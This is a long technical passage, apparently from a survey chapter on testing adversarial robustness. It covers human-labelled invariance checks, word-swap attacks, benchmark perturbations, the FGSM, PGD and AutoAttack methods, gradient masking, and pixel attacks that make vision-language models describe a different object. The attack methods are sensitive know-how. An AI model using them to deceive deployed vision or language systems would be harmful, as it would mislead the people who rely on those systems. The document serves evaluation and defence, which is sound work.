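Tramèr and colleagues deliberately searched for invariance failures. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had made networks robust to large changes. Their program took a test digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit (after small rotations, shifts and changes of size), and altered the test digit to resemble that image as closely as the size limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

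Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. The unaltered digits served as a control. All raters agreed on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling cannot explain the results for the altered digits.

| Budget per pixel | Label changed, digits altered by program | Label changed, digits altered by hand |
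|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The altered digits were tested on a network certified to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits at ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by a program, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. These agreement rates almost exactly match the shares of digits that people still gave their original label, as expected from a network that nearly always keeps its first answer.

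The certificate correctly proves that the network's answer will stay the same, but at this budget the answer often should change. Judging by the 50 digits altered by hand, a network that always agreed with people could score at most about 12% at ε = 0.4, or about 74% at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network scored above 89% at ε = 0.3. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the network's unchanged answers are wrong.

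The defended networks also did worse than an undefended one. On digits whose label had changed at ε = 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended model, agreed only 8% of the time, although its robust accuracy at that budget was 60% by the usual measure. Adversarial training with larger budgets lowered agreement further, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

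Tramèr and colleagues trace this to cues that work in the dataset but not for digits in general. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and this cue still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel. A network can rely on it and still do well on the test set, which contains no images halfway between two digits. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

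A related question for photographs is whether networks that resist small changes categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust networks would confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. The four networks tested matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

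The four networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because every human choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes had evidently not made these networks categorize pictures as people do.

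### Why a better distance formula won't solve the problem

A natural response is to measure the size of a change in a way that matches human judgement, which pixel distance clearly doesn't do. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise that nobody would notice, yet both are the same size by a standard formula.

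They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any input x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. A tester could use such a distance to separate changes that preserve the correct label from changes that alter it. They prove that building one is as hard as building a classifier that is never wrong.

Suppose someone has an aligned distance and stores one correctly labelled example of each class, such as one image for each of the ten digits. To classify a new digit, they measure its distance to all ten images and return the label of the nearest. This simple procedure never makes a mistake, because the definition of alignment guarantees that the nearest stored example is the one from the right class.

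Suppose someone has a perfect classifier and sets the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it doesn't. Inputs of the same class are then always closer together than inputs of different classes, so the distance is aligned.

A rough distance measure can still be useful, even though the lemma rules out a perfect one. A small size limit preserves most labels but excludes some larger changes that would also preserve them. People can also check whether each input in the test still has its original label, so the tester doesn't need to know the entire boundary between classes.

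### Word swaps that change the meaning

Readers can see every edit to a text, so testers have to judge from the start whether the meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. Earlier studies had asked raters how similar two texts were, which encourages high ratings because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they mean opposite things. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the paper's proposed pass mark of 4.

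One film review in the sample contained the phrase "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier labeled the new version negative, and the test counted that as an error because the original was positive.

The group then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its rules. Swapped words and whole sentences had to be much closer in meaning to the originals by automatic measures, and the changes could not add any errors that a grammar checker detected. The average rating rose to about 4. On five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. Without it, the success rate was 52.9–87.1%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two points.

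Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict thresholds exclude good synonyms along with bad ones, and a sentence can lose some of its meaning without changing its label. A film review, for example, can stay positive through quite clumsy edits. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the right answer, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. A tester who wants to know whether the label is still correct should ask raters for the label.

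Grammar is an even less reliable guide. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people made the word swaps, and 34.7% of the resulting texts had more grammatical errors than the originals.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much the rules for acceptable swaps affect an attack's success rate. They attacked one classifier of restaurant and shop reviews with the same search method under three sets of rules, and succeeded 39.5% of the time under the strictest set, 63.2% under the middle one and 93.2% under the loosest. Looser rules allowed more candidate swaps.

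In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of published attacks on five language tasks and had five crowd workers label each surviving text. To qualify, workers first had to label at least 85% of a practice set correctly. A text went into the benchmark only if at least four of the five workers agreed and the majority label matched the original.

According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the later breakdown gives a lower rate. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, either because they fooled only one of the models used to make them or because they altered too many words. Of the remaining texts, annotators rejected 30% to 40% for lack of agreement and 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so roughly half or more of the texts that people read were invalid.

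The filters probably raised this share. They kept texts that fooled several models at once, and a text whose correct label has changed will be counted as fooling every competent model.

Typing errors reduced agreement among annotators less than word swaps did. Before any human filtering, agreement on the sentiment task was 0.50 for TextBugger, which misspells words, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which swaps them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even in the finished benchmark, a single annotator matched the majority only 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, so a model's score there should not be compared with 100%.

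### Edits meant to change the answer

A tester can also alter an input so that its correct answer changes, then check whether the model gives the new answer. This directly tests for invariance failures and works well in mathematics and programming, where someone can work out the new answer and check it.

*DS-1000* (2022), a set of data-science programming problems, separated two kinds of edit. Surface edits reworded a problem without changing its solution. Other edits changed the solution without making the problem harder, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. After edits that changed the solution, the code model Codex still gave the original solution in 36% of cases, a sign that it had memorised those solutions.

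The edit should be small and should not make the problem harder, because otherwise a wrong answer is difficult to interpret. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) applies such rules to logic puzzles. The edited puzzle must stay close to the original text, be solvable by the same principle, and be about as difficult. It must also have exactly one solution, which must differ from the original solution.

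In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke the rule about difficulty. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American school competitions, and wrote two new versions of each, one simple and one hard. The original solution method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one, which needed more advanced mathematics. Both versions had new answers, and a second annotator checked each one. The researchers also rechecked every problem on which the model o1-mini disagreed with the annotators.

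| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two strongest models in the table did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so they had not just memorised answers. MetaMath probably had, because its accuracy on problems from MATH's training set fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions, while its accuracy on problems from the test set rose from 5.2% to 7.8%.

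The drops on the hard versions are more difficult to interpret, because those problems are also harder for people. Huang and colleagues therefore read the incorrect solutions. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to present, and the probability that they sit next to each other is 1/12. The hard version puts the presenters in order and requires the first to sit beside the second and the second beside the third, so the second must be in the middle. This is true in a third of the arrangements where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts, and in about three of the ten failures it treated the new condition as the original one.

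Huang and colleagues estimated from 20 errors per model that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Those percentages represent only eight and five errors, so the difference means little. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are far better at mathematics. The scores are therefore out of date, but public test problems still end up in training data.

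Later work has varied the design. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from mathematics problems, and some models still produced the original answer by the original reasoning. That hints at memorisation, though the missing question is often easy to guess. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes a problem's numbers automatically, which makes new versions easy to produce. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of problems by fixed rules, partly because a language model's rewording can make a problem ambiguous.

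Edits meant to change an answer can also fail. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to introduce mistakes into 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning. Based on three other language-model judgements per step, the average success rate was 97.8%, which would leave about 280 steps still correct. People agreed with GPT-5.2's judgements 95.9% of the time overall, but only 90.0% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

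When a test alters problems so that their correct answers change, the most informative number is the share of altered problems on which the model still gives the original answer. A model that has memorised the original problem will tend to make this particular mistake, while a model that finds the new problem difficult will make various mistakes. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions because the original answer is the only possible wrong answer.

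### A checking routine

The routine below suits tests where people can judge the correct answer. For mathematics or code, a second expert can replace the panel by solving each changed problem without seeing the expected answer.

1. **Attack the size limit first.** Before testing any model, ask someone to change the correct answer by hand within the budget, on about 50 inputs. If they often succeed, lower the budget. On MNIST at 0.4, a program changed the label of 37% of digits and a person changed 88%, so an automatic check alone would have missed most of the problem.

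2. **Sample from both outcomes.** Draw changed inputs at random from those that fooled the model and from those that didn't, because invariance failures hide among the apparent successes. Mix in unaltered inputs as a control. Repeat this for each model, since attacks on robust networks tend to produce more images that also mislead people.

3. **Ask for the label.** Raters should not see the original input, its label or the model's answer. Give them the task's own labels plus "cannot tell", and ask how confident they are. Without a "cannot tell" option they have to guess, and some guesses will match the original label by luck.

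4. **Check the raters.** Reznik and colleagues collected ten judgements per image and included five obvious pictures and 30 repeats in each session. They looked for answers given in under a second, mistakes on the obvious pictures, inconsistent answers to repeats and long runs of the same answer, and excluded four of 64 participants.

5. **Choose a threshold that suits the number of labels.** Suppose five raters guess at random and the tester requires four votes for the original label. With ten labels, an unreadable input passes about 0.05% of the time. With two labels it passes 19% of the time, so a two-label task needs more raters or a stricter rule.

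6. **Mark each input by what the raters saw.** If they agree on the original label, the usual marking stands. If they agree on a new one, mark the model against that. If they don't agree, or mostly choose "cannot tell", leave the input out and report how many there were.

7. **Report how much the sample can show.** If none of n randomly chosen inputs turns out to be invalid, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled 25 masked photographs at each level of difficulty and were right more than 93% of the time. This confirms that the pictures were generally readable, but even a perfect result on 25 images would leave room for about 12% invalid ones. With 300 images the figure is 1%. Publish the raw score, the corrected score and the human accuracy on the same inputs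 side by side.

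## Testing with small changes to pixels and sound

An image or a sound recording is a list of numbers, so a tester can subtract the original from the altered version, measure the difference with a formula, and state exactly how much change a test allows. An attacker with access to the model can also search efficiently for changes that cause errors, by calculating whether to raise or lower each number.

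### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ = x′ − x for the change to an input with m numbers, and δᵢ for the change to the i-th number. Testers usually measure δ with one of four formulas, called norms:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L0 norm counts how many input values changed, regardless of how much. A limit on L0 allows a few drastic changes, such as turning ten pixels from black to white, but not a faint tint over the whole picture. (L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double its L0 size.) The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on L1 allows a few large changes or many small ones.

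The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one. It squares each change before adding them up, so large changes count disproportionately. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives the same L2 norm as changing 100 pixels by 0.05 each. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so under an L∞ limit of ε, every input value can change by up to ε at once.

The same ε allows very different changes under different norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limits for its leaderboard's CIFAR10 tests at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 limit. A change of 0.5 in L2, spread evenly, moves each value by about 2.3/255, but an attacker could instead change a single value by 0.5, which the L∞ limit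 forbids. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a result under one doesn't determine the result under the other. A reported ε can't be interpreted without the norm and the pixel scale, since some papers count from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255.

### One classifier under each norm

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results to get a score. It labels the input "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture of a cat scores +0.5, and none of its input values is already at its minimum or maximum.

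With an L∞ budget of 0.06, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.06 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.006. Together they lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, so the answer becomes "dog".

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.006 = 0.06. The classifier would make an error only if the score fell by more than 0.5, which is over eight standard deviations, so a tester who tried random changes would almost certainly never see an error.

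With an L2 budget, the attacker does best by changing each input in proportion to its weight. The weights have an L2 norm of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so a budget of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.3 and the attack fails. With an L0 budget, the attacker can change only a few inputs, each by at most 1 in this example. Changing an input by 1 lowers the score by 0.1, so changing five brings the score to zero and changing a sixth flips the answer.

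| Norm | Budget | Largest fall in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.06 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| L2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| L2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| L1 | 4 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| L0 (at most 1 per input) | 5 inputs | 0.5 | 0 |
| L0 (at most 1 per input) | 6 inputs | 0.6 | −0.1 |

For the L1, L2 and L∞ rows, one formula gives the fall for any weights w:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

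An L∞ attack can therefore shift the model's output in proportion to the sum of all the weights' sizes, while an L1 attack can shift it only in proportion to the size of the largest weight. A model that spreads its decision over many pixels is more exposed to L∞ attacks, and one that depends heavily on a few pixels is more exposed to L1 attacks.

### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

A real network isn't linear, but an attacker can treat it as linear close to a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

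$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the worst possible L∞ change within that budget. One linear model's error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25. For deep networks, the method only approximates the worst change, but often well enough to cause errors. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

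If the loss curves between x and x′, one long step can miss errors that lie in between or off to the side. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_S\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, S is the perturbation set, and Π_S is the projection, which returns an image to the nearest point in S. An L∞ test runs as follows:

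1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. If the budget is 8/255 and a pixel started at 100, its value has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step that takes it to 109 ends at 108. Values also have to stay between 0 and 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
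5. Restart from other random points, and count the image as a failure if any run finds an error.

With an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself. If the total change exceeds the budget, the projection scales every part of it down by the same factor.

Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that attackers who use only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they accepted that a few isolated higher peaks might exist. Their defence has held up well. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR10 in 2017, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%.

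PGD made many other defences look much more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons for this. Testers have to guess the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result. The loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so a long run isn't necessarily a strong attack.

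The other cause is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. If z_j is the model's score for label j and y is the correct label, it equals

$$L=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the model's decisions, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a similar effect in a published CIFAR10 model. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack found far more errors.

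They replaced PGD with a version called Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. They also designed a second loss,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j\;-\;z_y}{s_1-s_3},$$

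where s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest of the model's scores. It is positive only when the model prefers a wrong label. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the fraction, so inflated scores can't hide the gradient.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a form of the new loss to target each of nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

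Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows the typical gain over plain PGD. On 50 images, a well-defended network had 58% accuracy under plain PGD, 54% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 52% with the second loss added.

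### Changes to sound

A digital recording stores the height of a sound wave at regular intervals. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a five-second clip contains 80,000 numbers. The tester can use the same norms and the same loop of gradient, step and projection, but has to adapt the rest of the test.

Speech recognisers return a transcript, so the loss has to cover a whole sentence. In an untargeted test, the tester might measure the share of words the system gets wrong. A targeted test succeeds only if the system produces a particular sentence. Many recognisers first convert the wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time. The tester should calculate the gradient through that conversion as well, since an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound a loudspeaker could play.

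The same hiss can be inaudible under loud speech and obvious in a pause, so an absolute budget isn't very informative. A tester can measure the change relative to the recording, in decibels:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

A change that peaks at 1% of the recording's peak is at −40 decibels, and one that peaks at 0.1% is at −60. A limit set this way is an L∞ limit scaled to the loudest moment of each clip, so a change that meets it can stand out in the quiet parts. Testers can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each short stretch of the clip, and should have people listen to a sample of the altered clips.

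Random noise is an even worse substitute for an attack on sound than for one on small images, because sound clips have more inputs. In the linear example with 100 inputs, a coordinated change moves the score ten times as far as a typical random one. With 80,000 equally weighted samples, the factor is √80,000, or about 283. So a speech system that copes with background hiss may still fail on a much quieter change designed to fool it.

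Many audio tests feed the altered file straight to the model. If someone plays the file through a loudspeaker instead, the echoes, background noise and microphone alter the sound again and may undo a finely tuned change. An attack's success on files therefore doesn't show that it would work across a room.

There are fewer tools and less evidence for sound than for images. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing toolkit with more than 50 attacks, only two of which are for audio. One popular family of image defences uses a generative model to clean up each input first, but Talluri notes that nobody has properly evaluated these defences on audio.

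### What a failure shows

A successful attack shows that the model's response is steep, whatever the cause. In the linear example, the score falls by 0.6 although no input moves by more than 0.06. Researchers disagree more about why models respond so steeply.

One explanation, by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are nearly linear, so many tiny effects add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at the edges, and the paper's method finds every edge that a straight line through the input space crosses. If a network were exactly linear around an image, a nearby attacked version should lie on the same piece. Instead, the path to the attacked image crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions typically crossed more than random directions did. The networks were therefore not exactly linear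 around the images, but neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so the small effects may still add up much as they do in the example.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

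$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label on ordinary images, but a small change from the allowed set Δ can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

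Their main experiment tested whether such patterns exist. They took a training image, such as a photo of a dog, and picked a random label, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, then stored it with that label. A person would still see a dog, now with the wrong label. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network only on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

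The new network classified the unaltered photographs well. Its training labels were connected only to the tiny pixel changes, so it can't have learned much about cats from the visible contents of the images. The changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. This would also explain why an attack built on one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same patterns.

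In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images, keeping mainly the features that this network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that was accurate on normal images and fairly robust under attack. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

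Critics have narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns, so a network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some errors have other causes. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a feature could meet their definition by combining a robust feature with a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on real photographs, as theirs did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the patterns are useful in any general sense. The question is fair because the main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues extracts the patterns with one ordinary classifier and tests them by training another.

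A single failure therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on a real but fragile pattern or has a plain defect. A tester can find out by repeating the relabelling experiment with the attack in question. If a new network trained on the mislabelled images does well on ordinary ones, the attack exploits patterns that predict the answer. If the network learns nothing, the attack probably works some other way.

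### When a pass comes from a failed search

A model may score high only because the attack had no usable gradient. The simplest check is to raise the budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so a perfect search would never succeed less often. Once the attacker may replace every pixel value, the success rate should come close to 100%. If it levels off well below that, something is wrong with the attack. Adding steps is a weaker check, because the success rate of plain PGD often levels off early even on models with usable gradients.

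The RobustBench leaderboard also records several cases of the warning sign mentioned earlier, in which a black-box attack finds errors that a white-box attack missed. One defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% when testers restarted the gradient-free Square Attack 30 times. An attack designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%.

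Another team added a new component to an existing robust network. The original had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the new version scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Testers then attacked the original network and tried the resulting images on the new one. Its accuracy fell to 64.20%, which showed that the component had made errors harder to find without making the network more robust.

Talluri summarises two more cases. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings. The defences that clean images with a generative model looked strong, but their robustness collapsed when testers calculated the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

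To check for gradient masking, a tester can run a gradient-free attack with many restarts, try adversarial images made against a similar undefended model, and count how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero. If a step in the model has no useful gradient, the tester can substitute the gradient of a smooth approximation. Even if the model still passes, the result applies only to the stated norm and budget. Other types of change need separate tests. Some of the model's unchanged answers may also be wrong, because the altered image now shows something else.

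### The RobustBench standing

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to exclude models with masked gradients from its leaderboard as far as possible. They accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves, and if anyone finds a stronger attack on it, they publish the lower accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result.

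On CIFAR10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still the best as of April 2026, classifying 73.71% of images correctly under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. An undefended network on the same list is right on 94.78% of unaltered images and on none under attack. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first because he uses only AutoAttack, under which it scores 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a step to Bartoldson's network, and when testers attacked it with a smooth approximation of that step, its score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

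The table gives the best model for each of four tests. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 labels, and CIFAR100 is like CIFAR10 but has 100 labels. The last column is Bunzel's estimate of the accuracy lost by making models robust, measured as the average gap on unaltered images between the listed robust models and undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Best model, unaltered images | Best model, under attack | Average cost on unaltered images |
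|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8.5 points |

The figures for lost accuracy are rough. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel had no figure for exactly the same design and used one from a related design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR100 is 14.0 points. The rows also shouldn't be ranked against each other, since the number of labels, the norm and the perturbation budget all differ. ImageNet looks easier than CIFAR100 partly because its budget is half as large.

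### Attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Because the output is free text, an attacker can try to replace the model's description of the picture, and the tester needs a stricter criterion for success than whether a label changed.

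In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) count a dog as completely replaced by a cat only if the model names the cat as the main object in the altered picture, confirms that there is a cat, and denies that there is a dog. The attacker knows the whole model and adjusts the pixels until each visual token resembles the token at the same position in a real picture of the replacement object. Zhang and colleagues tested 469 pairs of pictures on two models.

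| L∞ budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At small perturbation budgets, a model's output often includes both objects, blended into one plausible scene. A tester who checked only for a cat would measure a success rate at 4/255 more than twice as high as one who required complete replacement. On video, where the attacker can alter many frames, complete replacement reached 35.9% on Qwen3-VL at 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit pixel can store.

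The comparison with an older method also shows that a weak attack can make a model look robust. The older method adjusts the picture until the model produces a chosen sentence in answer to one question. Its complete-replacement rate stayed near 24% between 4/255 and 16/255, while the new attack's rate rose from 38.2% to 72%. The older method's rate stayed flat because its objective rewarded mentioning the cat but never penalised mentioning the dog. These figures assume ideal conditions for the attacker, since the altered pictures didn't have to work after compression or resizing, or on any other model.

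Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models they tested. This takes much less computation than running the attack through the whole model. Their smallest perturbation budget was 0.05 (about 13/255), roughly three times as large as 4/255.

| Model | Any wrong description, ε = 0.05 | Chosen description, ε = 0.05 | Chosen description, ε = 0.20 |
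|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but their targeted search may have been a poor fit for this model. Its success rate stayed at about 2% while the budget grew fourfold, and the untargeted attack on the same encoder nearly always worked. Results for Qwen2.5-VL show how much the search matters. Zhang and colleagues fully replaced the content in 33.0% of cases at 4/255, while Zini and colleagues got the chosen description in only 9.2% at about 13/255. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different image pairs and possibly different sizes of the model, but the 9.2% figure clearly isn't a measure of the model's robustness.

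Another language model judged whether two descriptions matched. Descriptions of the same picture can vary without any attack, so anyone repeating the untargeted test should also run the judge on two descriptions of the same unaltered picture, for many pictures, and report how often it finds a difference.

An attacker can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy by changing few pixels. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) allowed changes only along two thin crossing lines, which cover 1,532 pixels, or about 1.04%, of a 384 × 384 image. They also limited how much each pixel's value could change, so the test combines an L0 limit with an L∞ limit. They tested CLIP-type image encoders, which match pictures with text and are used in many vision-language models. On 300 photographs, accuracy fell from 97% to 30% for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, from 93% to 40.67% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and from 98%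 to 63.71% for EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14.

The position of the cross was fixed in advance. An attacker who could choose which 1,532 pixels to change could do at least as well, so the results probably understate what an L0 attack of this size could do. The changes may be visible, although the paper calls them imperceptible. GPT-4o rated the altered images between 2.71 and 2.89 for naturalness on a four-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the originals.

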